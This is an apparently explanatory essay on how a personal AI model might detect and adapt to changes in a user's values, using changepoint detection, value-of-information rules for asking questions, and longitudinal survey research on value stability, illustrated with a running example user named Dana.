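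*PREFER* (2026) shows the lag in a system that summarizes product reviews according to what each reader cares about. As a simulated reader's interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another, both versions of the system trailed behind because feedback arrived only after each summary. The version that chose its material partly at random caught up better than the one that didn't. A reader who sees only what she used to like has little chance to show that she now likes something else. Similarly, if Dana's assistant accepts every late call without asking, it will get few scores to learn from, whatever its forgetting factor.

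*SPRInG* (2026) replaces the steady rate with selective updates. It compares how well a general model and the user's personalized model predict each new response to pick out interactions that look new, then retrains the personalized model only on those. This saves computing and keeps the model from overfitting to what it already knows. But a temporary change, such as an evening off with the flu, also looks new, as does the first evening of a lasting change.

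## Detecting a sudden change and deciding whether to ask

A constant forgetting factor suits a value that changes a little every week. It handles sudden changes badly, because the assistant should keep all its evidence until the change and then discard almost all of it. A low gain makes the assistant slow to catch up after the change, but raising the gain wastes good evidence during the stable months before it.

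The assistant doesn't know the date of the break, so it can't simply count the choices since then. But it can give every possible date a probability and revise these probabilities after each choice. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) and *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems* (Fearnhead and Liu) present independently developed methods for doing this as the data arrive.

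### Run lengths and resets

The method tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last break. It also needs a *hazard rate* $h$, the prior probability that a break occurs at any given step. For every run length that is still possible, the assistant stores a probability and a tally of Dana's choices during that run. Each new choice triggers four steps:

1. For each run length, the assistant works out how probable the new choice was, judging only by that run's tally.
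2. Each run grows by one. Its new weight is its old probability, times the result of step 1, times $1-h$.
3. A new run starts, containing only the new choice. Its weight is $h$ times the probability of that choice for someone with no record.
4. The assistant divides all the weights by their sum, which turns them back into probabilities, and adds the new choice to each tally.

In symbols, the weights are

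$$W_n(r+1) = (1-h)\,L(x_n\mid r)\,P_{n-1}(r), \qquad W_n(1) = h\,L(x_n\mid 0)$$

Here $P_{n-1}(r)$ is the probability of run length $r$ before the new choice $x_n$, and $L(x_n\mid r)$ is how probable that choice was given the $r$ choices before it. To predict the next choice, the assistant averages over the run lengths:

$$P(x_{n+1}) = \sum_r P_n(r)\,L(x_{n+1}\mid r)$$

(This leaves out the small chance of a new break before the next choice.) The assistant therefore never has to decide whether a break has happened. If there is a 30 percent chance that Dana changed three weeks ago, the prediction based only on the last three weeks gets 30 percent of the weight.

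The equations follow Fearnhead and Liu's convention, in which a new run already includes the latest observation. Adams and MacKay place the break after the latest observation, so a run of length zero has no data yet. With a constant hazard rate, the probability of that empty run always equals the hazard rate, whatever Dana does, so a developer can't use it to detect a break. The evidence for a break appears in the probabilities of runs of length one, two and three.

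### Dana's first five free evenings

Suppose the assistant has seen ten of Dana's choices, nine of them for work, and treats them as one run. The hazard rate is 0.02, an average of one break per fifty clashes, or about one a year. At the start of a run, the assistant considers every rate of choosing evenings from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After $a$ late calls and $b$ free evenings, this *uniform prior* gives a probability of $(b+1)/(a+b+2)$ that Dana next chooses an evening. Mellor and Shapiro (2013) use the same formula in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* for gambling machines whose payout rates change without warning.

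Dana now chooses a free evening. The probability of this choice was 2/12, or about 0.17, if nothing has changed, and 1/2 if a break came just before it. The weights are $0.98 \times 0.167 = 0.163$ and $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, so the probability of a break is $0.01/0.173$, or about 6 percent. The table continues the calculation. Its second column counts only a break just before the first free evening, and the third also allows for later breaks. The last two columns compare the averaged prediction, based on the second column, with one that weights every choice equally.

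| Free evenings in a row | Break just before the first | Break at any point since | Chance the next choice is an evening | Same chance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 26% | 23% |
| 2 | 15% | 18% | 36% | 29% |
| 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% | 33% |
| 4 | 53% | 60% | 62% | 38% |
| 5 | 71% | 77% | 73% | 41% |

After five free evenings, the old choices have only a 23 percent chance of belonging to the current run. If Dana had taken five more late calls instead, that chance would be 96 percent. A forgetting factor of 0.9 would have cut the weight of the old choices to 59 percent in both cases.

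A longer record makes the method react faster, because choosing a free evening over work is more surprising from someone whose habits the assistant knows well. A plain average reacts more slowly as the record grows. If the user chose work in 45 of 50 past choices, the probability of a change is 8 percent after the first free evening, 31 percent after the second and 69 percent after the third.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well. The estimated run length fell to zero where the average reading jumped between rock layers, and the error bars on the predictions then immediately widened. An assistant should likewise become less sure of what Dana values after a sudden change and give heavy weight to her next few choices.

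The exact method stores one tally for every past choice, so long streams of data require a lot of memory and computation. To reduce this, Adams and MacKay drop run lengths with negligible probability, Fearnhead and Liu keep a fixed number of them, and *Bagel* (2026) merges them. The exact method can handle fifty choices a year without these approximations.

### What the assistant assumes about breaks

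The hazard rate matters a lot when the assistant has seen only a few surprising choices. The next table again counts only a break just before the first free evening.

| Hazard rate | Breaks expected | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | One in 200 clashes | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% | 38% |
| 0.02 | One in 50 | 6% | 15% | 32% | 53% | 71% |
| 0.1 | One in 10 | 25% | 49% | 72% | 86% | 93% |

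Mellor and Shapiro also let the method learn the hazard rate. If it has counted $a$ breaks in $t$ steps, its estimate is $(a+1)/(t+2)$. After a year of fifty clashes without a break, this gives 1/52, close to the 0.02 used above. But that record is compatible with any rate from nearly zero to almost 0.06, so one user's data isn't enough to estimate the rate precisely.

The rate can vary. Adams and MacKay let it depend on how long the current run has lasted, and a developer could also let it depend on news from the user. If Dana had just mentioned a new baby and the assistant raised the rate to 0.2 for that week, it would put the probability of a break at 43 percent after a single free evening.

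The uniform prior is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it implies that a break could leave Dana valuing anything, including work as much as before. If the assistant expected a changed Dana to choose the evening four times in five, three free evenings would mean a 49 percent chance of a break instead of 32 percent, but the assistant would be slower to notice other kinds of change. *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (Fearnhead and Liu, 2011) offers a compromise in which the new run may depend on the one before it. This seems right for people, because their values rarely change completely overnight.

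A developer must also decide whether a break in one preference should count as a break in all of them. Mellor and Shapiro compared a model in which all the machines change at once with one in which each changes separately. When the machines changed together, the shared model located the breaks more accurately, because observations from every machine were evidence about the same break. A bereavement may change much of what Dana cares about, but a new client probably won't. If the assistant used a shared model for both, her free evenings could lead it to discard what it knows about her diet.

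### Surprises that aren't breaks

Standard changepoint detection often mistakes outliers for breaks. In April 2013, a false tweet caused a brief, sharp fall in US share prices. In *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) ran the standard method on that day's Dow Jones index, and it detected three breaks. Their own version, which limits how much an extreme value can change the estimates, detected none. According to *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025), the data may even support a break on each side of a single outlier. In *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) show that a method can withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers only if it caps the penalty for fitting a point badly.

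These repairs help with Dana's scores but not with her yes-or-no choices, because no single choice can be extreme. The danger with those choices is a cluster of exceptions with one cause, such as three weeks with a guest. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues, 2021) has a better model for this. The study used satellite data on forests in Myanmar, and its filters sometimes missed clouds. The model gives outliers their own state, which the data can enter at any time and leave without starting a new run.

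In Dana's case, suppose that a passing spell and a break are equally likely to begin at any clash, that a spell lasts for three clashes, and that during a spell she chooses the evening nine times in ten. After she has chosen the evening three times, the chance of a break is 17 percent and the chance of a spell is 48 percent. A fourth such choice, when the spell should be over, raises the chance of a break to 40 percent. Allowing for temporary causes such as flu and visitors therefore delays the assistant by about a week.

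Slow drift causes a different error. In a simulation in *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), standard changepoint methods noticed the start of a gradual change very late, then treated it as finished while it was still under way. However, they raised no false alarms, while the model built for gradual change raised a few. If Dana moves from one free evening in ten to eight in ten over a year, an assistant that looks only for breaks will pick some week in the middle, discard everything before it and treat the new level as settled. *SPRInG* assumes that users' preferences mostly drift this way and seldom shift in discrete steps. If so, a developer might combine the two methods, using a small steady gain within each run and a reset when the evidence for a break is strong.

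The third complication is that people go back to what they valued before. Dana may return to late work when her sabbatical money runs out. *Bagel* divided several days of traffic to an AI coding service into four stretches, which roughly separated the weekend from the working week. Standard changepoint detection would treat the following Saturday as entirely new. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) points out that some learning systems cannot recover old experience once they drop the model that held it.

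An old record saves the assistant from relearning Dana's preferences and also helps it notice that she has gone back to them. Suppose she has chosen evenings nine times out of ten since her change and then takes three late calls in a row. Without older data, the probability of a new break is 32 percent, as before. It rises to 44 percent if the assistant still has her earlier work-first record and expects half of all breaks to be returns to it. But old data can mislead, since Dana may return to work on different terms. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) tests whether current observations support using an old block of data, and separately limits how much influence any one block can have.

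Sometimes both values are current. Dana might put work first during tax season and evenings first the rest of the year. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system that can narrow an old belief to one setting instead of replacing it. In simulated conversations where a user's wishes depended on the setting, the system narrowed the belief 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a simpler system that marks the old entry as superseded.

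### How people react to surprises

Experiments suggest that people, too, learn faster after a surprise. In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues asked volunteers to choose repeatedly between two colors, one of which would pay out. In one phase the better color stayed the same and paid out 75 percent of the time. In another it paid out 80 percent of the time, but the better color switched every 30 or 40 trials. Volunteers' choices implied a higher gain, which psychologists call the learning rate, when the better color kept switching.

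Matthew Nassar and colleagues looked at single surprises in 2010. Their participants predicted the next number in a noisy series whose average jumped now and then. They moved their predictions most after large errors, and less the longer a run had lasted. A simplified form of changepoint detection reproduced this pattern with a gain of

$$g = \Omega + \frac{1-\Omega}{r+1}$$

where $\Omega$ is the probability that a break has just occurred and $r$ is the expected run length before the new number. After ten quiet observations the gain is 0.09 if a break is out of the question, 0.55 if it is as likely as not, and 1 if it is certain. Participants differed a great deal, and the model explained this by letting each of them assume a different hazard rate.

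Later researchers questioned what these experiments show. Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw argued in 2021 that a learner has to estimate both how often the world changes and how noisy it is, while most earlier studies had looked at only one. A person who underestimates noise behaves much like one who overestimates change. In the same year, Charles Findling, Nicolas Chopin and Etienne Koechlin found that a model that doesn't estimate how often the world changes explained people's choices better than models that do. It assumed only that people's mental calculations are imprecise, and that they become less precise the more a belief has to change.

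The basic finding that people learn faster after surprises holds up despite both criticisms, although its cause is disputed. It concerns how people track payouts and numbers over an hour or two, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often values change. But Piray and Daw's point does apply to assistants. If an assistant underestimates how erratic Dana's choices normally are, it will mistake ordinary exceptions for changes in what Dana values.

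### From a probability to a decision

To decide what to do with the next call, the assistant needs to know how bad each mistake would be, as well as the 32 percent chance of a break. Suppose a short question annoys Dana, which counts as 1 unit of harm. Acting on a stale value, by accepting a call she no longer wants, counts as 5. Wrongly dropping a value she still holds counts as 20, since declining the call may lose her a client. These numbers are invented, but the method works for any others.

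If $p$ is the probability of a break, the expected loss is $5p$ for keeping the old value and $20(1-p)$ for dropping it. The loss from asking is 1, provided she answers correctly.

| Free evenings in a row | Probability of a break | Keep | Drop | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.3 | 18.8 | 1 | Keep |
| 2 | 15% | 0.8 | 17.0 | 1 | Keep |
| 3 | 32% | 1.6 | 13.7 | 1 | Ask |
| 4 | 53% | 2.6 | 9.5 | 1 | Ask |
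| 5 | 71% | 3.6 | 5.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 6 | 84% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1 | Ask |

Asking becomes better than keeping the old value once $p$ passes 20 percent, so the assistant should ask after the third free evening. If it can't ask, it should drop the old value only when $5p$ exceeds $20(1-p)$. That happens when $p$ passes 80 percent, after the sixth evening. Between the fourth evening and the sixth, it would keep accepting calls that Dana probably doesn't want, because wrongly dropping the value is four times as bad as wrongly keeping it.

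The figure of 5 can understate the harm that stale values do. *TEPA* (2026) tested AI agents on users whose preferences had completely reversed. An agent that only added entries to its memory succeeded in 14 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for an agent with no memory. If the harm of acting on a stale value were also set at 20, the assistant should ask Dana after her first free evening.

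*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent should ask a question only if the expected gain from acting on the answer, rather than acting now, exceeds the penalty for asking. After Dana's third free evening, the gain is 1.6 and the penalty is 1, so the assistant should ask.

A common alternative is to ask whenever the system's confidence falls below a fixed level, which ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared this rule with the value rule in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a small penalty for each question, the value rule scored 14.1 points and the best confidence threshold scored 11.5. Across all tasks and penalty sizes, the value rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

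The rule accounts for only one step ahead. If another clash is due tomorrow and today's client can wait, Dana's next choice will provide evidence without burdening her.

The assistant also has options between keeping a value and dropping it. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) lets the system apply new information only in the current context, which for Dana would mean declining this week's call and leaving her profile alone. When the options seem equally good, its rules favor the one that commits the system to less, on the assumption that a wrong lasting update does more harm than a needless question. The paper doesn't measure either harm. Hossain and colleagues' system can also quarantine a surprising claim, keeping it out of replies and deleting it after about two weeks if nothing supports it. Two weeks would be too short for Dana, who faces only two more clashes in that time.

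Asking can also be unnecessary when mistakes are easy to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and waiting for a correction. Suppose Dana could reverse either mistake at a cost of 1 before the client heard anything. After three free evenings, accepting the call provisionally would have an expected cost of 0.32, because she would have to step in only if she had changed, while asking would cost 1 every time.

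In a test on household planning, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse. But language models simulated the users, and real people can tire of making corrections. Shi et al. (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 11 experienced users of AI assistants and identified barriers that keep them from giving good feedback. If Dana says nothing after a wrongly accepted call, she may have given up on correcting the assistant.

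### Whether assistants ask, and whether people want them to

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied what people want an assistant to do when it isn't sure about a preference. They showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. When the preference was settled, 90 percent chose a reply that acted on it. When it was uncertain, only 8.5 percent did. Most of the rest split almost evenly between checking whether the preference still held (28 percent), asking for missing information (27 percent) and offering options without committing to one (27 percent). Offering options was about as popular as either kind of question, and it may require less of the user. However, the annotators were judging other people's conversations and didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

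The eight models that Dey and colleagues tested mostly still acted on the old preference. This was the main approach in 59 percent of replies when the preference was uncertain and in 52 percent when the user had already revised it. Under uncertainty, the models picked a suitable reply from a list 82 percent of the time but wrote one only 37 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-5.4, wrote one 62 percent of the time. Newer models may do better.

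Using instructions and examples to tell the models when to ask generally made them more cautious everywhere, even where the preference was settled. Training worked better. When Dey and colleagues rewarded four smaller models for matching people's preferred approach in each situation, 65.5 percent of replies were suitable, compared with 55.5 percent after ordinary training.

### Tired users, leading questions and wrong answers

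Nobody has measured well how much a question burdens the user. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), a chatbot interviewed 30 people about symptoms. The 19 who filled in the questionnaire were mostly positive, though some complained that questions were repetitive or jumbled, or that several were packed into one. But people expect questions in a medical interview. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 heavy chatbot users about what tires them, and they complained of retyping the same instructions and rereading long answers. A good question might save them some of that work.

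How often an assistant asks depends on the rule it follows. Hossain and colleagues allow at most one question for every twelve interactions, which could mean almost one a day for someone who uses an assistant ten times a day. An assistant that asked Dana after three exceptions in a row would ask far less often. At the earlier estimate of one false alarm per value every twenty years, an assistant tracking thirty such values would ask her one or two needless questions a year, and more if exceptions cluster.

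The wording of the question also affects the answer. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says. Suppose 15 percent of people who haven't changed would still say yes to "Do you prefer free evenings now?" If Dana says yes after three free evenings, the probability of a break rises only to 76 percent, which isn't enough to justify dropping the old value. "Shall I keep taking late calls as usual?" biases the answer toward the old value instead. A fairer question would name both options and add a third, such as "just for this month", since a temporary change is often the most likely explanation.

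Even a neutral question can get a wrong answer. Dana may be exhausted when she replies, or may describe the person she would like to be. People can also be mistaken about their own choices. In an experiment published in 2005 by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they hadn't chosen. Dana surely knows her working life better than the participants knew those faces, but her account of why she stayed home three times may still be a guess.

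Hossain and colleagues prove a condition for when such questions are worthwhile. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, asking pays when the cost of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the chance of error without asking. Dana's costs are unequal, and this makes the condition stricter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that her answer is wrong, whichever way she has answered. If the assistant acts on what she says, the expected cost of asking is

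$$1 + \varepsilon\,\bigl[\,5p + 20(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

After three free evenings, the term in brackets is 15.2 and keeping the old value results in a loss of 1.6, so asking is worthwhile only if Dana's answers are wrong less than about 4 percent of the time. This limit rises to about 13 percent after four free evenings and about 27 percent after five. If one answer in ten is wrong, the assistant should wait until the fourth free evening to ask.

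The studies provide little evidence of how often real users would answer incorrectly when asked about a possible change. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users. Hossain and colleagues collected real conversations from 40 people over two to three weeks, but when they replayed the conversations, they answered the system's questions with stored answers that were correct by design. To estimate the error rate for real users, a developer could ask people about a possible change and then compare their answers with their choices over the following months.

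## How fast people's values change

To choose a rate of forgetting, a developer needs to know how fast people's values change. The rates of drift and of breaks in Dana's case were invented. Sociologists and psychologists have asked real people the same questions years apart, and their results suggest that most adults' values change much more slowly than Dana's.

### Lasting change and fluctuation in surveys

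Someone who answers a question differently in 2008 and 2010 may have changed her mind for good, or she may have a settled view and sometimes stray from it. A third interview in 2012 helps to tell which. If she changed her mind, her 2012 answer should resemble her 2010 answer more than her 2008 one. If she has a settled view, the two earlier answers should predict the third equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behavior in the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey followed three groups of American adults, interviewing each group three times over four years. For each question Kiley and Vaisey estimated

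$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,\bigl[\phi\,y_2 + (1-\phi)\,y_1\bigr]$$

A person's first two answers to a question can be used to predict their third. The second answer's share of the prediction is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if changes last. Most estimates of this share fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 questions, about 40 percent, there was no evidence of lasting change.

One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 switched sides between the first two interviews. If all of them had merely wavered, about half, or 129, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low. If $L$ people changed for good, all of them would repeat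 their new answer, along with half of the other $257-L$. Setting $L+(257-L)/2$ equal to 147 gives $L=37$, or 1.6 percent of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1 percent for most questions and at no more than 5 percent for any. If they calculated those limits the same way, both should be doubled, but lasting change would still be rare.

Lasting change was more common in habits than in private attitudes. People who started going to church or to bars tended to keep going, perhaps because they made friends there. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change in a period when political leaders were changing their positions. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or younger showed lasting change. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest $\phi$, mainly because a new president took office between two of the interviews.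 A new president, like Dana's paid-off loan, can change people's answers without changing their values.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalyzed the same questions separately for each group, using a model that has to fit all three answers rather than only predict the last. Settled views explained the answers better in 71 percent of 536 cases, lasting change explained them better in 16 percent, and the rest were unclear.

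Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. In 2023 the sociologist Philipp Lersch analyzed 428 questions from five countries, using records that covered between 3 and 36 years. A model in which each person's views could change at a steady rate fit best for 297 questions, and a model of settled views fit best for 112. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the two sides disagree less than these counts suggest. In Lersch's data, people moved by an average of only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean.

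Edelmann and colleagues therefore asked how much people change instead of whether they do. They pooled the surveys used in the earlier studies, which gave them 609 questions, and split the variance in the answers into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70 percent of the variance, lasting change for 3 to 8 percent, and fluctuation for the remaining 22 to 37 percent. Fluctuation includes passing changes of opinion and mistakes in answering.

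### From survey answers to a half-life

The Kalman filter can use these figures for drift and noise to calculate the best gain. If the total variance of the answers is 1, the noise is about 0.3. The drift is harder to estimate. Individuals may have moved further than Lersch's average of 0.07, because rises and falls could cancel out, and Edelmann and colleagues' shares suggest that they did. A person who moves a distance $D$ in a straight line over many evenly spaced interviews adds a variance of $D^2/12$, so a share of 3 to 8 percent corresponds to a movement of 0.6 to 1 standard deviation over the whole survey. This is probably too high, because a line fitted to a few noisy answers partly follows the noise. The table covers the range of drift estimates.

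| Typical movement in ten years | Half-life with 1 observation a year | With 10 a year | With 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 standard deviations | 17 years | 5.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 9 months | 4 months |
| 1.0 | 1.2 years | 5 months | 2 months |

Dana would come just below the last row. Relative to the noise in her scores, her values change about 17 times as much in a year as those of someone in the first row.

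The right half-life also depends on how much evidence the assistant gets. If a user reveals her priorities every week, the assistant has plenty of recent evidence and can discount the old. For a user who reveals them once a year, it needs to use much older evidence, even if her values change at the same rate. A developer who sets one half-life in months for everybody will therefore get it wrong either for users who reveal their priorities often or for those who rarely do.

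The surveys also suggest a lower hazard rate for breaks. If 1.6 percent of people change their minds for good in two years, and each faces fifty relevant choices a year, there is one break in about 6,000 choices. The earlier examples assumed one in 50. For a user who chose work in 45 of 50 past clashes, the probability of a break at that higher rate was 69 percent after three free evenings. At the lower rate, it is 29 percent after five and 64 percent after six. Opinions about abortion may be a poor guide to opinions about late calls, but an assistant that expects every value to break once a year is surely too quick to infer a break.

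Leaving fluctuation aside, Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change made up 5 to 14 percent of the variance for the middle half of their questions. If noise and survey length were similar across those questions, their best half-lives would differ by a factor of only about 1.7. In the earlier example, the best gains for thrift and travel differed by a factor of 18. Using one gain for many values may therefore do less harm than that example suggests, although some topics are exceptions. Life satisfaction and personal finances changed most, while religious identity and views on gender roles changed very little.

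### Basic values, age and life events

Most of these survey questions concern attitudes, which are narrower than values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, that people in many cultures recognize. According to *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025), basic values and social attitudes both change gradually, and values seem to influence attitudes more than attitudes influence values.

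*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports on Germans who were 21 on average in 1990. Researchers asked about their values repeatedly until 2016 and grouped the values into four broad types. One type, conservation, covers security, conformity and tradition. Its correlation from one survey to the next was 0.46 at first and 0.72 by the time the participants were in their forties. The correlation for self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, rose from 0.43 to 0.64.

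Noise lowers correlations even when nobody changes, so a correlation of 0.46 reflects less change than it seems to. If 30 percent of the variance in the answers is noise, two surveys of people whose values haven't changed will correlate at only 0.70. By that standard, participants in their twenties had changed rank on conservation, but those in their forties hardly had. The correlation without any change would probably be somewhat higher than 0.70, since averaging several questions removes some of the noise. Correlations also don't detect changes that everyone shares, because they only measure people's positions relative to one another.

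Dutch data show a similar age pattern but don't settle whether age or generation causes it. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi) followed 1,599 people for twelve years and found clear differences between generations. Millennials revised their values faster than older people, according to VU Amsterdam, where Leijen works. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) used 10,860 people from the same household survey and found differences between age groups but few between generations. In either case, an assistant should update faster for younger users. If age is the cause, it should also slow down as they get older.

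Starting a new job or course of study may not change people's values much. In 2014 Anat Bardi and colleagues published three studies, one each of police recruits, students of psychology or business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three, people's values already suited the new setting soon after they arrived, which suggests they had chosen it partly because of those values. Only the migrants, whose lives had changed the most, showed clear signs of adapting afterward. Pettigrew's police recruit who becomes more conformist may therefore be unusual.

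Even changes that follow migration can be temporary. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed ethnic Finns before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. Some of their values shifted soon after the move, then returned toward their old levels within about two years. The researchers also studied Finnish couples who became parents, and found that mothers came to care more about conservation values while fathers changed little. So an assistant that raises its hazard rate when a baby arrives should not assume it knows the parent's new values.

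The effects of such events are also small compared with the noise. Edelmann and colleagues cite a study of education in which the largest effect was a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations in moral relativism, among people with graduate degrees in the humanities, arts or social sciences. The noise in a single survey answer is around 0.55. An assistant that already knew the user's old level would need about 30 new observations to tell a shift of 0.2 from noise with ordinary confidence, which would take seven months at Dana's rate.

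### Can people predict their own changes?

People may underestimate how much their values will change, so a developer who asks users how long they expect their values to last, instead of estimating it, may get unreliable answers. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported on studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. People reported more change in their personalities, values and tastes than people ten years younger predicted. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end of history illusion.

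The gap doesn't prove that anyone is mistaken. Suppose Dana's concern for money is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over the next decade. Her best single forecast is no change, yet in ten years she will correctly report a change of one point. A group of people like her would show the "illusion" without having any false beliefs about how changeable they are.

Memory is also unreliable evidence, because people may exaggerate how different they used to be. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* asked 124 British undergraduates to rate the importance of values in their past, present and future, but such ratings reveal only what people believe about their past. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues compared the changes people reported with those measured by a survey that had tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart. The reported changes were about as large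 as the measured ones. However, two noisy tests will differ even for someone who hasn't changed, so the measured changes were themselves too large.

It is still unclear how much people underestimate future changes in their values. If Dana says she will always put family first, the assistant should treat this as strong evidence of what she values today, but weak evidence of how quickly it should forget those values.

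### What a single message reveals

An assistant mostly has to infer what people think from remarks made for other purposes, whereas surveys ask them directly. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, studied a similar problem using Reddit posts. For each of 1,667 users, they took three posts from different forums and had a language model fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author. The questionnaires covered 26 scales, including all ten of Schwartz's values. About 74 percent of the variance in scores was between posts by the same user, and 26 percent was between users. Values varied within a person about as much as personality and attitudes to risk did.

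The 74 percent includes errors in reading the posts, and the 26 percent may be almost entirely chance, so the split can't be taken at face value as showing that one post reflects the author's present situation more than her lasting character. Even if users didn't differ at all, their averages over three random posts would still vary, with a third of the variance of single posts. A simple comparison would then attribute $\frac{1/3}{1+1/3}$, or 25 percent, of the variance to differences between users. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for these differences is inflated. They also argue that noise wouldn't give such similar results on all 26 scales, but with three posts per user, pure noise would give about 25 percent on every scale.

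Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, corrected for this on the five personality scales, and the share of variance between users fell to 1.3 percent. People probably differ more than this, since stable differences make up more than half of the variance in surveys. The more likely explanation is that the method can't measure much of a person's character from a single post. Harry and colleagues scored every post with two methods, and the two sets of scores for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06.

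Some of the variation within users was real. Posts in a personal finance forum expressed more concern for security and achievement, and posts in a suicide forum expressed more distress. This is consistent with research that used better measurements. In studies the psychologist William Fleeson published in 2001, people recorded their own behavior several times a day. Each person's behavior varied widely from hour to hour, but their average was very similar from one week to the next.

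Fleeson's finding is the best argument for tracking values slowly and momentary states quickly. An assistant can keep an estimate of each and add them to predict the next score. Suppose its estimate of Dana's value is 8, and after a terrible day she says something that it scores as 1. The error is $-7$. A gain of 0.01 lowers the value estimate to 7.93, and a gain of 0.4 sets a temporary state of $-2.8$. For the rest of the evening, the assistant expects a score of about 5.1 and declines a call that it isn't sure she wants. If the state halves every day, the assistant expects about 7.9 again a week later. With a single gain, it would have to either ignore the bad day or let it affect predictions for months.

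The Reddit results also suggest that the half-lives in the table are too short for an assistant that learns only from casual remarks. The best memory length grows with the square root of the noise. If a remark reveals as little about stable differences as the original 26 percent implies, the memory should be about two and a half times as long as for survey answers. If the figure is 1.3 percent, it should be about thirteen times as long. An assistant can do better by giving more weight to direct statements and choices that involve a sacrifice than to the tone of a message.

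Harry and colleagues also tested whether language models respond to a person's state. Three models, including GPT-4o, gave similar answers for all six psychological profiles they received. However, the prompt told the models to answer as the person described, so the test measured role-play and is little evidence of how an assistant would treat a distressed user.

### Rates for values, tastes and moods

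For broad values such as security or family, a half-life of about a year is a reasonable starting point if the assistant gets evidence every week or two. It should be longer for users who reveal little, and shorter for users in their twenties. The assistant should forget a mood within hours or days, though none of these studies measured how long moods last.

Tastes, such as a liking for spicy food or a kind of music, are the hardest case. Kiley and Vaisey say that their data can't be used to draw conclusions about musical styles, and the other surveys concentrate on opinions, values and habits. A half-life of a few months would be a guess. Mistakes about tastes usually do little harm and are easy to correct, so it may be better to guess too short than too long.

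The surveys can't track phases that last longer than a mood but are too short to be a lasting change in values. Their interviews are one or two years apart, so a three-month phase, such as a sabbatical or a period of caring for a sick parent, shows up as fluctuation if it coincides with an interview and otherwise not at all. An assistant that manages Dana's calendar has to account for such a phase while it lasts. This is a reason to update faster than the surveys suggest, or to keep a third estimate that fades over weeks.

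Averages also hide the few people who change a lot. If 3.5 percent of people moved by two standard deviations in ten years and everyone else stayed the same, the average movement would be 0.07 standard deviations, the figure from Lersch's data. A half-life of more than two years would suit nearly everyone in that population, but the assistant would take more than two years to get even halfway to the new values of the people who changed. A slow rate is therefore safe only if the assistant can also detect a sudden change.

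## How assistants' memory systems forget

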